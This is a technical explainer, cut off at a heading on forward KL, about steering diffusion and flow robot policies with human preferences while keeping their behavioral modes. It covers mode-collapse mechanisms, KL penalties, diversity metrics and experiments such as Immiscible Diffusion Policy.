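# Steering generative robot policies without collapsing the diversity of their behavior

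## Generative robot policies and the ways preferences change them

A generative robot policy is a controller that turns an observation and a sample of random noise into a movement. The noise lets a single policy do the same task in several ways. Engineers train these policies on demonstrations, usually recordings of people operating the robot by remote control. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a working policy, then adapts it to what a particular user wants.

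Suppose a robot arm has to reach across a table with a post in the middle. About half the demonstrations go left around the post and the rest go right, and the policy learned both routes. One user wants the arm always to go left because a colleague sits on the right. Another does not care about the side and only wants the arm to move faster.

Researchers have studied tasks that resemble both wishes. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulated task in which an arm must get past six obstacles to a finish line. There are 24 ways through, and the dataset holds four human demonstrations of each. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sped up a real arm that put a cube on a plate. Using a user's judgments on 150 of the arm's own attempts, it cut the average time from 19.8 seconds to 10.8, and the success rate stayed above 90% for most of the process.

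A user who asks for speed expresses no preference about which side of the post the arm passes. The average completion time does not show whether the faster arm can still pass on either side.

### From noise to a movement

The obvious way to copy demonstrations is regression: a network sees the observation, outputs an action, and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance from what the human did. With the post in the way this fails, and a line of arithmetic is enough to see why. Say the left route passes 10 cm to one side of the post's center and the right route 10 cm to the other. An output of $x$ then costs on average

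$$\tfrac12(x-10)^2+\tfrac12(x+10)^2 = x^2+100,$$

which is smallest at $x=0$. The best answer under this loss is to drive into the post. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same failure in the policies that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) has traditionally used. Those policies output a single bell curve over actions. Given two good routes, the curve tends to settle between them, where the unsafe actions are.

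Diffusion policies, which Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diffusion Policy*, go about it differently. Training takes a demonstrated action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy will output all at once, and adds a random amount of Gaussian noise to it. The network sees the noisy chunk and the observation and has to guess the noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(a^k,k,o)\big\|^2 .$$

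Here $o$ is the observation, $\epsilon$ the noise, $a^k$ the chunk with level-$k$ noise added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network. To act, the policy starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, subtracts part of the estimated noise, and repeats until a clean chunk remains. In their real-robot experiments, Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels and used 10 to generate each chunk, which took about a tenth of a second.

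This loss is also a squared error, but it doesn't make the policy average the two routes and hit the post, because the network averages only over the demonstrations that could have produced the noisy chunk it is given. Early on, when the noise is heavy, those demonstrations include both routes, so the estimate is a blend of the two. A few steps later, the random noise has tipped the chunk slightly toward one side, say the left. Hardly any right-hand demonstrations could have produced that chunk, so the network now averages almost entirely over left-hand ones.

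Flow policies reach the same end by a straighter road. Training draws a noise sample $z$ and a demonstrated chunk $a$ and connects them with a line, $x_t=(1-t)z+ta$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The velocity along that line is $a-z$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,o)-(a-z)\big\|^2 .$$

To act, the policy starts at a fresh noise sample and follows the learned velocities in small steps, $x_{t+\delta}=x_t+\delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t,o)$. No noise is added after the start, so for a given observation the starting noise determines the action, including the side of the post. Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *MOSS* that with an ideal flow, the space of starting noise divides into zones, one for each way of acting, and the probability of starting in a zone equals the probability of its way of acting. In practice, limited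 data and coarse steps blur the borders between zones. Diffusion policies have the same property under samplers that add no noise along the way.

The largest robot policies now work like this too. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) builds one by attaching a 300-million-parameter flow network to a 3-billion-parameter model pre-trained on images and text. The resulting model generates each chunk of 50 actions in 10 integration steps and can control a robot at up to 50 actions per second. Rho and colleagues' cube-moving arm ran on its successor, π0.5.

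Choosing actions in chunks improves speed and also helps a policy commit to one way round an obstacle. A policy that drew every action independently could pick left now and right a moment later, and dither in front of the obstacle. Chi and colleagues tested their policy on pushing a T-shaped block, where the tool can go round the block on either side. The policy used both sides across rollouts (complete attempts at the task) but stuck to one side within each. Results like that led people to expect generative policies to keep whatever variety the demonstrations contain, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* that the policies can lose it before any fine-tuning begins.

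### What counts as a different way

A behavioral mode is one distinct way of doing a task. Ma and colleagues define it as a family of action sequences that follow the same qualitative strategy, such as going left round the post. In statistics, a mode is instead a local peak of a probability density. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, point out that the statistical definition is impractical for diffusion and flow policies because nobody can write down their densities.

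So researchers often list the modes by hand for each task. Jia and colleagues label each rollout with a descriptor, such as which box the robot pushed first, and count the rollouts with each label. They are careful not to be misled by a policy that always goes left from some starting positions and always right from others. Both modes appear in the count, even though the policy only ever does one of them from any given start. Detecting this requires running the policy many times from the same starting position.

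The list also limits which changes anyone can notice. A tally of left and right passes will not show that all the slow, wide passes have disappeared, which a preference for speed is likely to cause.

A policy's repertoire is the set of modes it produces with non-negligible probability. Narrowing means losing some of these modes, and mode collapse means losing most of them or all but one.

### From comparisons to a reward

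People find it hard to write a formula for how a robot should move, but fairly easy to say which of two attempts they liked better. A preference pair records two pieces of behavior and which one the person chose. The pieces can be whole rollouts or something much smaller. In *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025), people compared pairs of single camera images taken from rollouts and said which state looked better or that the two were equally good. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) gets its pairs from corrections. When a person takes over the controls, their action chunk counts as preferred to the one the policy would have produced from the same starting point.

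To turn comparisons into something a training algorithm can use, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice. Every piece of behavior $\sigma$ has a hidden score $r(\sigma)$, its reward, and the chance that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^0$ is

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{e^{r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{r(\sigma^0)}+e^{r(\sigma^1)}} .$$

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An option that leads by one point is preferred with 73% probability, and one that leads by two points with 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and colleagues fit a network $r$ whose scores make the recorded answers as probable as possible, and use it as the reward.

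Maximizing expected reward can reduce the variety of a policy's behavior. Suppose the policy goes left with probability $p$ and right otherwise. Its expected reward is $p\,r_{\text{left}}+(1-p)\,r_{\text{right}}$. If the two routes score the same, every $p$ is equally good, so a policy that always goes left scores as well as one that uses both routes. If the left scores slightly higher, perhaps only because of noise in the labels, the unique optimum is $p=1$, and the right-hand route disappears even if nobody dislikes it.

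In a toy example from *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (Simsir and Oguz, 2026), a frozen policy has four goals that all give the same reward. Steering it with DSRL, an existing method that trains a second policy to choose the noise, narrowed its behavior to a subset of those goals.

### Tying the new policy to the old one

The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The starting point, the policy before fine-tuning, is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximizes reward minus a penalty,

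$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\,r(o,a)\,]-\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance and the penalty strength $\beta$ sets how much departing from the reference costs relative to reward. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is not symmetric and therefore comes in two directions:

$$\text{reverse KL: }\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(a|o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|o)}\right],\qquad
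\text{forward KL: }\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|o)}{\pi(a|o)}\right].$$

Reverse KL averages over samples from the new policy, while forward KL averages over samples from the reference policy. In the post example, suppose the reference policy goes left half the time.

| New policy goes left | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
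| 100% | 0.69 | infinite |

The reverse average leaves out any action the new policy never takes, so the penalty for dropping the right side entirely is barely larger than the penalty for almost dropping it. Chen and colleagues penalize the reverse divergence, as does most work on fine-tuning with preferences. The original imitation training uses the forward direction. Chi and colleagues note that the noise-guessing loss minimizes a bound on the divergence from the demonstrations to the policy, which is large when the policy omits a demonstrated route. Fine-tuning with a reverse penalty therefore replaces an objective that heavily penalizes losing a route with one that penalizes it only weakly.

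### The probability nobody can look up

Both divergences contain $\pi(a|o)$, the probability (strictly, the density) that the policy assigns to an action. Most reinforcement learning needs it too, because the standard update makes well-rewarded actions more probable, which requires computing how probable they were. This takes one line of algebra for a Gaussian policy, but it is the main technical difficulty for a generative policy, and fine-tuning methods differ largely in how they work around it.

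In a diffusion policy, many different denoising paths can end at the same chunk, and its probability is an integral over all of them. A flow policy has only one path to each chunk, but the flow squeezes and stretches the space of noise on the way, and the density changes accordingly:

$$\log\pi(a|o)=\log\mathcal{N}(z;0,I)-\int_0^1\nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(x_t,t,o)\,dt .$$

Computing the probability density of an action chunk $a$ requires tracing it back to its starting noise $z$ and adding up the divergence of the velocity field, its net rate of expansion, along the path. A chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each has 350 dimensions, so an exact answer needs around 350 derivative computations at each of ten steps. Training repeats this for every chunk in every batch. Random estimates take less computation but are noisier. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (McAllister, Ge and colleagues, 2025)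 calls the calculation computationally prohibitive.

Their own workaround is to use the training loss in place of the probability. If the updated network denoises a chunk better than the old one, that chunk has presumably become more likely, so they replace the ratio of new to old probability with $\exp(\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(a)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(a))$. However, the loss tracks a lower bound on the log-probability, and the gap between the bound and the true value can also change during training.

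The main alternative treats each denoising step as a separate decision. Each step samples from a Gaussian with a known formula, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. However, the chain of decisions is typically 10 to 50 times longer, which makes it harder to work out which decision earned the reward. Chen and colleagues take this approach and sum the KL divergence over the steps, which gives an upper bound on the reverse KL between the distributions of final action chunks.

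The "KL" in a training log for a diffusion or flow policy is probably a bound on the true KL or a substitute for it, so policies trained with two different methods may be at different distances from the reference even when their logged values are the same.

### Four places to intervene

A preference can enter such a system at four points:

1. Retraining on better rollouts: the policy makes many attempts, the user keeps the good ones, and the ordinary imitation loss does the rest, with no probabilities required.
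2. Learning from pairs: direct preference optimization (DPO) and its variants skip the separate reward network and raise the probability of the preferred chunk relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference policy.
3. Reinforcement learning: the policy practices, a learned reward scores each attempt, and training reinforces whatever scored well.
4. Steering: the policy's weights stay frozen, and a small added component chooses its starting noise or nudges the sampling toward preferred actions.

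Rho and colleagues compared one method of each type with their own on the same simulated tasks, using equal numbers of human labels, so the types can serve the same purpose. The classification is not strict, and Longhini and colleagues also include residual policies, in which reinforcement learning trains a small controller to correct the output of a frozen generative policy.

### Whether a lost mode is a loss

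Most papers in this area assume that variety is worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues make the clearest argument for it, which is that a robot will meet unseen states, meaning situations that its demonstrations and fine-tuning did not cover. For example, an obstacle may appear on the favored route, and a policy that has collapsed onto that route may fail even though its demonstrations contained a good alternative.

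The argument is reasonable, but it overlooks that varied behavior helps a robot only if the robot has a way to choose among its options. Suppose a box blocks one side of the post, with either side equally likely, and the policy cannot tell which. An arm that can only go left fails half the time, and so does one that picks a side at random. With one independent retry, the random arm fails only a quarter of the time, while the left-only arm repeats its mistake and still fails half the time. A sensor reading that the policy responds to correctly, or a planner that selects the mode, would reduce failures further.

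There is also evidence that variety matters less than people assumed, at least on ordinary tests. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow policies with plain regression on 28 common benchmarks, using identical network architectures. The two performed about equally well on most tasks, and flow did better mainly on tasks that demanded high precision. They argue that a controller needs only one action that works and does not have to reproduce the whole distribution of working actions. But a benchmark that leaves the robot's usual route open does not test how a policy behaves when that route is blocked.

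Safety and robustness can conflict. The user with a colleague on the right wants the right-hand route removed, because a policy that keeps it at 2% for variety will swing toward the colleague about once in fifty attempts. For the user who only wanted speed, the same route is a harmless backup.

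## Checking which behaviors the policy has before changing it

If an arm passes the post only on the left after fine-tuning, it may have done so before fine-tuning too. In that case, a gentler form of fine-tuning will not produce the right-hand route. Measuring the policy before and after fine-tuning, in the same way both times, shows whether fine-tuning removed that route.

### Running the check

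The check starts from a state where the task can be done in more than one way, such as with the gripper in front of the post and close to the middle. *MARS Policy* (2026) argues that a policy needs variety only at ambiguous decision points like this one and can behave deterministically elsewhere. A badly chosen state can hide a difference between policies. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a diffusion policy with a Gaussian one on Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, and varied only the block's starting angle. The two policies differed near the angle where the solution switches from clockwise to counterclockwise. At 190 degrees, the diffusion policy scored 0.467 bits on a measure that combines success with variety, and the Gaussian policy scored 0.012.

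From the chosen state, the tester runs the policy many times with fresh noise and sorts the rollouts into modes. Zhang and colleagues sort by the mode the robot attempted, so a route that the arm takes but fails to complete still counts. The tester needs to record both attempts and successes for each mode, then repeat the test from other starting states, keeping separate counts for each state.

The more rollouts we run without seeing a mode, the stronger the evidence that it is rare or absent. A mode with probability $p$ fails to appear in $n$ rollouts with probability $(1-p)^n$. If an arm swings toward the colleague 2% of the time, 50 rollouts will miss it 36% of the time. Seeing no right-hand pass in 50 rollouts rules out, at 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 6%. The limit is 14% with 20 rollouts and 0.3% with the 1,024 simulated episodes that Longhini and colleagues use.

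A thousand attempts on a real robot would take days. A faster test is to record one observation, draw a thousand action chunks from the policy without moving the robot, and check which way each one heads. This works for the post, where the first chunk probably commits the arm to a side. It works less well when the policy makes several choices in sequence, as in the simulated task with six obstacles and 24 routes, because the first chunk shows only the first choice.

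If nobody has listed the policy's modes, clustering its trajectories can suggest some. *Learning from the Test* (2026), which looks for failures in agents trained by reinforcement learning, starts with every trajectory as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It measures closeness with dynamic time warping, which stretches trajectories in time so that a slow one can line up with a fast one. The number of clusters depends on the distance at which merging stops. A simple simulated car had three or four behavioral patterns at the three thresholds tried, but a simulated walker had hundreds even at the loosest threshold.

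*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) clusters the demonstrations instead, grouping the action chunks that people produced from similar observations. The method recovered the true number of modes on synthetic data. On robot demonstrations of grasping tissue in two ways, its estimate came close to two only when the chunks were long enough. It is best to treat each cluster as a candidate mode until someone has watched a few rollouts from it.

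### What the usual numbers measure

Let $K$ be the number of modes on the list, $p_i$ the share of rollouts in mode $i$, and $s_i$ the success rate of those rollouts, with $s_i=0$ if the mode never appears. Three common measures follow directly from the counts:

$$\text{mode entropy}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log_K p_i,\qquad
\text{mode-averaged success}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i,$$

$$\text{mode coverage at }0.8=\frac{\text{number of modes with } s_i\ge 0.8}{K}.$$

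Mode entropy in this form comes from Jia and colleagues, who use a logarithm with base $K$ so that the result runs from 0 (always the same mode) to 1 (all modes equally often). The other two are the measures that Longhini and colleagues report beside it. Here is how they come out for four invented policies on a task with four modes:

| Share of rollouts in each mode | Success within each mode used | Overall success | Mode-averaged success | Coverage at 0.8 | Mode entropy |
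|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | 0.68 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 0.79 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 |

Longhini and colleagues got exactly the four values in the first row when they used DSRL, the noise-steering method, to fine-tune a policy that started with four goals.

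Entropy ranks the third policy above the second, although the third has lost a mode and the second has all four. Entropy measures evenness, and three equal shares are more even than a 70/10/10/10 split. It also doesn't account for success, so a policy that fails in four different ways can score 1. Mode-averaged success doesn't account for how often the policy uses each mode. The second policy scores 1.00 although it uses three of its modes only 10% of the time each, and it would still score 1.00 if each of those appeared in one rollout in a thousand, provided the test was long enough to include them. Coverage depends on where the threshold lies, which is why the last policy scores zero. It is also noisy for rare modes. A 10% mode gets about five attempts in a 50-rollout test, and a second failure changes it from covered to not covered.

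All of these measures need to be read alongside the raw counts and compared with the demonstrations. Jia and colleagues collected roughly equal numbers of demonstrations for each behavior, so an entropy of 1 means that the policy matches its data. If the demonstrations were split 70/10/10/10 across four behaviors, a policy that imitated them perfectly would score 0.68, and a policy that scored 1 would not match them.

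A policy that always goes left from some starting positions and always right from others can reach an entropy of 1 when its rollouts are pooled. To avoid this, Jia and colleagues compute the entropy separately for each starting state and then average the results. This conditional entropy, which is 0 for the policy above, is the one to record.

### How much the baseline varies

D3IL, the benchmark that Jia and colleagues built around these measures, has five kinds of task for a simulated arm. Besides avoiding the obstacles, the arm aligns a box by pushing it from inside or outside (2 behaviors), pushes two blocks to two targets (4), sorts up to six blocks by color (20 orders), and stacks three blocks (6 orders). People provided the demonstrations, between 96 and about 2,000 per task.

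The type of policy strongly affects how diverse its behavior is. On the obstacle task, plain regression with a transformer network succeeded 83% of the time with an entropy of zero, while a diffusion policy with a similar network succeeded 93% of the time with an entropy of 0.90. Choosing a policy by success rate alone can sacrifice diversity. On the box-alignment task, the most successful policy, at 89%, used a variational autoencoder (an older kind of generative model) and had an entropy of only 0.025. The best diffusion policies had success rates a few percentage points lower, but their entropies were around 0.7.

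But diffusion policies don't always behave diversely. The policy with an entropy of 0.90 on the obstacle task scored 0.43 on sorting two blocks and 0.22 on stacking the first block, with success rates of 85% and 90%. On the alignment task, its entropy was 0.66 when it received exact object positions and 0.09 when it received camera images, where it also succeeded much less often. More denoising steps increased diversity without lowering the success rate, so the baseline should use the same number of steps as the deployed robot.

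Baselines can differ even on the same task. Longhini and colleagues trained their own diffusion policy on the obstacle task, using 1,000 demonstrations from a motion planner. Before fine-tuning, it had an entropy of 0.63 and covered 20 of the 24 routes. One of their fine-tuning runs reduced coverage to 10 routes but lowered entropy only to 0.58.

### When different actions make the same trajectory

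A fourth measure skips the list of modes. The tester draws $n$ action chunks from the policy at one observation and looks at how far each is from its neighbors. Simsir and Oguz use the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator,

$$\hat H=\psi(n)-\psi(k)+\log c_D+\frac{D}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\rho_i ,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from chunk $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor, $D$ is how many numbers a chunk contains, $c_D$ is the volume of a unit ball in $D$ dimensions, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. Widely scattered chunks have distant neighbors and therefore a high entropy. They average the result over many observations. The number has no natural zero or maximum, so it is useful only for comparing policies on the same task with the same settings.

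Entropy is attractive for monitoring a training run because it needs no labels, but it is a poor detector of lost modes. Suppose a policy has two well-separated, equally likely modes and loses one. The true entropy falls by $\log 2\approx 0.69$. A chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each has $D=350$ dimensions, and making the remaining mode just 0.2% wider in every dimension raises the entropy by $350\log 1.002\approx 0.70$, which is enough to hide the loss.

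The jitter may not even change what the robot does. An arm with seven joints has one more than it needs to put its gripper at a given position and angle, so it can swing its elbow while the gripper stays still. Longhini and colleagues use such redundant arms to explain why variety in actions does not guarantee variety in trajectories, since many different joint commands lead to nearly the same gripper path. They therefore use mutual information to measure variety in the states the robot visits rather than in its actions. Whether the elbow's motion counts depends on the user, since it matters when someone is sitting beside the arm but not for placing a cube on a plate.

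Simsir and Oguz measured diversity at both levels, in actions and in goals reached, for DPPO, which applies reinforcement learning to the individual denoising steps. On a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen, DPPO's action entropy stayed close to that of the original policy throughout training. On a toy task with four goals, they counted which goal each of 1,000 rollouts reached and found that DPPO gradually lost some of the goals. The tasks differ, so the results do not contradict each other, but the pen result alone would not justify saying that DPPO preserves modes.

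### Policies that collapse during imitation

A policy trained on balanced demonstrations can still favor one behavior. To avoid favoring either direction in Push-T, Zhang and colleagues started the block 180 degrees from its target, which makes the clockwise and counterclockwise solutions mirror images. They used 206 expert demonstrations and made half of every training batch the mirror image of the other half. They then trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in random seed and ran each 50 times.

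On average, 97.6% of a policy's rollouts went in one direction. Eight of the ten policies never went the other way, and the other two went in their dominant direction in 88% of rollouts on average. The dominant direction differed from seed to seed, so the task was not the cause. The block covered 95% of its target on average, so a tester who looked only at that score would have found nothing wrong.

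One possible culprit is the sampler, which removes the noise in a limited number of steps. Zhang and colleagues ruled it out by replacing the trained network with an exact formula. Given the expert chunks $a_1,\dots,a_N$ for one observation and a noisy chunk $x$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best guess at the clean chunk is a weighted average in which nearby expert chunks count most (leaving aside a rescaling of $x$):

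$$\hat a(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=e^{-\|x-a_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

With the same sampler, this analytical denoiser went clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often. In another test, both kinds of denoiser started from the same 256 noise samples, and each output was matched to the nearest expert chunk. The analytical denoiser's outputs matched 174 different chunks. The trained networks' outputs matched 2.6 on average, and for three of the ten networks, all 256 outputs matched the same chunk. So the networks had lost one direction and most of the variety within the direction they kept.

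The post uses a simple case to explain why training would do this. With one route 10 cm to either side, the formula reduces to $\hat a(x)=10\tanh(10x/\sigma^2)$. For a noisy position 2 cm left of center, the best guess is only 0.5 cm to the left when $\sigma$ is 20 cm, but 6.6 cm to the left when $\sigma$ falls to 5 cm. A network has to learn this sharpening from examples. Ordinary training pairs each demonstrated chunk with random noise, so near the center almost identical inputs come with opposite answers.

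Zhang and colleagues argue that robot actions are especially prone to this because action chunks have fewer dimensions than images and lie close together. The two routes therefore overlap through much of the denoising. If the network's output changes too little in response to its input, the sample has not settled on one route by the end of denoising. A small asymmetry left over from training can then send nearly every sample down the same route.

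They checked the flatness directly by moving the noisy input along the line between the two modes and measuring how much the predicted clean chunk changed. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, the analytical denoiser's prediction changed by 4.29 and the trained networks' by 0.24.

### Matching the noise to the actions

Their remedy, Immiscible Diffusion Policy, changes only the pairing. For a batch of $B$ chunks the training program draws $B$ noise samples as usual. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to find the best one-to-one matching, to choose the pairing $m$ that minimizes the total distance

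$$\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big\|\tilde a_i-\epsilon_{m(i)}\big\| ,$$

where $\tilde a_i$ is chunk $i$ after rescaling each of its numbers to mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch. Left-hand chunks now tend to get noise from one region and right-hand chunks from another, so the network sees fewer contradictory examples. The architecture, the form of the loss and the sampler stay as they were. With this change the prediction moved by 1.93 in the flatness test, or 45% of the ideal.

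Zhang and colleagues compared standard and matched training on seven tasks, the last two on a real humanoid robot:

| Task | Share of rarest mode, standard | Share of rarest mode, matched | Success, standard | Success, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (2 modes; target covered) | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack Blocks (2) | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place Bread (2) | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
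| Place Shoe (4) | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR Code (4) | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Fruit-to-Plate (2) | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can-to-Bin (2) | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

Variety increases greatly on every task, but overall success falls on several. Most of the drop seems to come from the recovered modes, which the policy performs badly. In the QR code task, the mode that had been missing succeeded only 40% of the time. The overall success rate includes those failures but doesn't penalize the old policy for never attempting the missing modes. Averaged over the four modes, the published success rates instead rise from 0.61 to 0.68 on the QR code task and from 0.75 to 0.94 on the shoe task. The humanoid results rest on one trained policy per method and about 20 attempts each, so a fall from 75% to 60% amounts to three attempts and could easily be chance.

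The results also depend on when matching starts. On Push-T, matching from the start gave the same balance as matching from epoch 50 but lowered the covered area from 95% to 90%. Waiting until epoch 100 kept the covered area but let the dominant direction grow from 65% of rollouts to 77%. Zhang and colleagues therefore start matching at the first checkpoint where the task score reaches 60% and every mode still appears. The training needs no mode labels, but this rule does because someone has to count the modes.

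The same experiments show that standard training increasingly concentrates the rollouts. This may partly explain why other diffusion policies, such as those in D3IL, keep much more variety. It also means that the check applies to only one checkpoint, and a later one from the same run may have fewer modes.

If the reference policy has already collapsed, a strong reverse KL penalty meant to preserve variety during fine-tuning preserves the collapse instead, because it penalizes actions that the reference rarely takes. For example, if the reference never turns the block counterclockwise, the penalty makes that direction very hard to recover. It is therefore better to repair the policy before fine-tuning, by retraining it with matched noise or by some other means.

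### The case that variety does not matter on benchmarks

Pan and colleagues also found one-sided policies on Push-T but drew a different conclusion. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, they argue that generative policies do not owe their success on benchmarks to multimodality. Part of their evidence is the near-tie with regression on 28 benchmarks. They ran three further experiments to test whether flow policies win in the exceptions because they handle several modes.

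They first sampled many actions at states where several choices should be open: the symmetric position in Push-T, the start of a kitchen task whose subtasks can go in any order, and the moment before insertion in Tool-Hang, a high-precision task. In each case the actions formed one cluster. Next they replaced the sampled action with the average of 64 samples. Averaging would make a policy with two separate routes drive into the post, but success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% in the kitchen and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang.

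For the last experiment, Pan and colleagues removed the variety from the Tool-Hang data by recording new demonstrations from a flow policy with its noise fixed at zero. Flow policies trained on the new data still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on the original human data. They describe the gap as narrowing somewhat, but it shrank by more than half, from 20 points to 8. It is hard to know how much of that was due to variety, because a flow policy's demonstrations differ from a person's in other ways, such as being free of pauses and corrections.

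They attribute the missing modes to sparse data. Observations have so many dimensions that two demonstrations rarely show different actions in nearly the same situation, so the policy learns one action for one observation and another for a nearby observation. This probably holds for many datasets, but it does not explain the mirrored Push-T experiment, in which both directions were present for the same observation and the analytical denoiser recovered them.

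In the kitchen task, regression completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow did over 1,000 runs per method. A regression policy has no randomness, so all of its variety must come from differences between the situations it meets. Conditional entropy is meant to detect this case, where a policy produces many orders overall but only one from any exact starting state.

### A two-step policy that matches flow

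If variety is not the reason, something else must explain why flow wins on precise tasks. Pan and colleagues built a stripped-down policy to find out. Their minimal iterative policy (MIP) makes two guesses at the action, and the training loss grades both:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\pi_\theta(o,0,0)-a\big\|^2+\big\|\pi_\theta(o,\,0.9a+0.1z,\,0.9)-a\big\|^2\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary regression. In the second, the network receives the correct action with a little noise $z$ mixed in and has to recover the original action. At run time there is no noise. The network makes a first guess $\hat a_0$ and refines it by computing $\pi_\theta(o,0.9\hat a_0,0.9)$.

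MIP always gives the same action for the same observation, yet it performs about as well as flow. On the ten long tasks of LIBERO, a benchmark for VLAs, π0 succeeded 82.2% of the time when fine-tuned with MIP, 81.6% with flow and 78.0% with regression. On Tool-Hang, MIP averaged 80%. Removing the training noise lowered this to 54%, as did keeping the noise but making only one guess. The benefit comes from refining a guess in steps and adding noise during training, so that the later step learns to correct errors in the earlier one.

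*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* shows a limit to this argument. On the tissue-grasping task, regression averaged the two grasps and never succeeded, while a generative policy that had collapsed to one of them succeeded 85% of the time. When demonstrations really conflict, a policy has to avoid averaging them, but it can do that by keeping only one mode, and an ordinary success test will barely detect that the other is missing.

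### From benchmarks to unusual conditions

Pan and colleagues tested policies in states near those in the demonstrations, which they reached by disturbing the actions in expert trajectories. They measured how far each policy's action lay from combinations of the expert's actions in neighboring states. Flow and MIP stayed closer to the expert's actions than regression did, although all the policies had similar errors on held-out demonstrations. MIP's actions don't vary for a given observation, so variety cannot explain why it stayed close. On this evidence, there is little reason to seek a larger repertoire of behaviors just to help a policy recover from small slips.

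A slip of that kind leaves the usual route open, but a box on the left of the post blocks it, and neither team tested anything like that. Even Zhang and colleagues started every evaluation from a state in which all the modes were feasible. A deterministic policy might still go right because the box changes its input image, but nothing in its training makes that likely.

Pan and colleagues leave two other cases open. The first is multi-task data, where the same scene may more often require different actions. The second is fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. There, having several behaviors could matter even if the final robot needs only one route, because a policy that always goes left gets no rewards from going right and so can't learn whether that route is faster.

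## Choosing the penalty: what staying close to the original policy preserves

Suppose the check shows that the arm passes the post on each side half the time, and a learned reward scores the left route 1.0 and the right route 0.9, perhaps because the left is slightly faster. If fine-tuning finds the best policy under the penalized objective, we can calculate how often the arm will still go right with a few lines of algebra.

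### The best policy under reverse KL

The reward and the reverse penalty are both averages over the new policy's actions, so they fit under one expectation. Leaving out the observation to keep the formulas short,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}\Big].$$

Dividing the denominator on the right by its total, $Z$, gives a probability distribution $\pi^*$. The objective then equals $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$. Nothing the policy does can change $Z$, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is

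$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the gap of 0.1 between the routes makes the left one $e^{1}\approx 2.7$ times as likely as the right, a 73/27 split. At $\beta=0.02$, the same gap makes the left route $e^{5}\approx 148$ times as likely, a 99.3/0.7 split.

The formula gives a nonzero probability to every action that the reference policy can take. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is of little use to a robot because the probability can be extremely small. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes $\beta=0.001$ as a common setting for language models. With that value, the right-hand route keeps a probability of about $4\times10^{-44}$.

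### The best policy under forward KL

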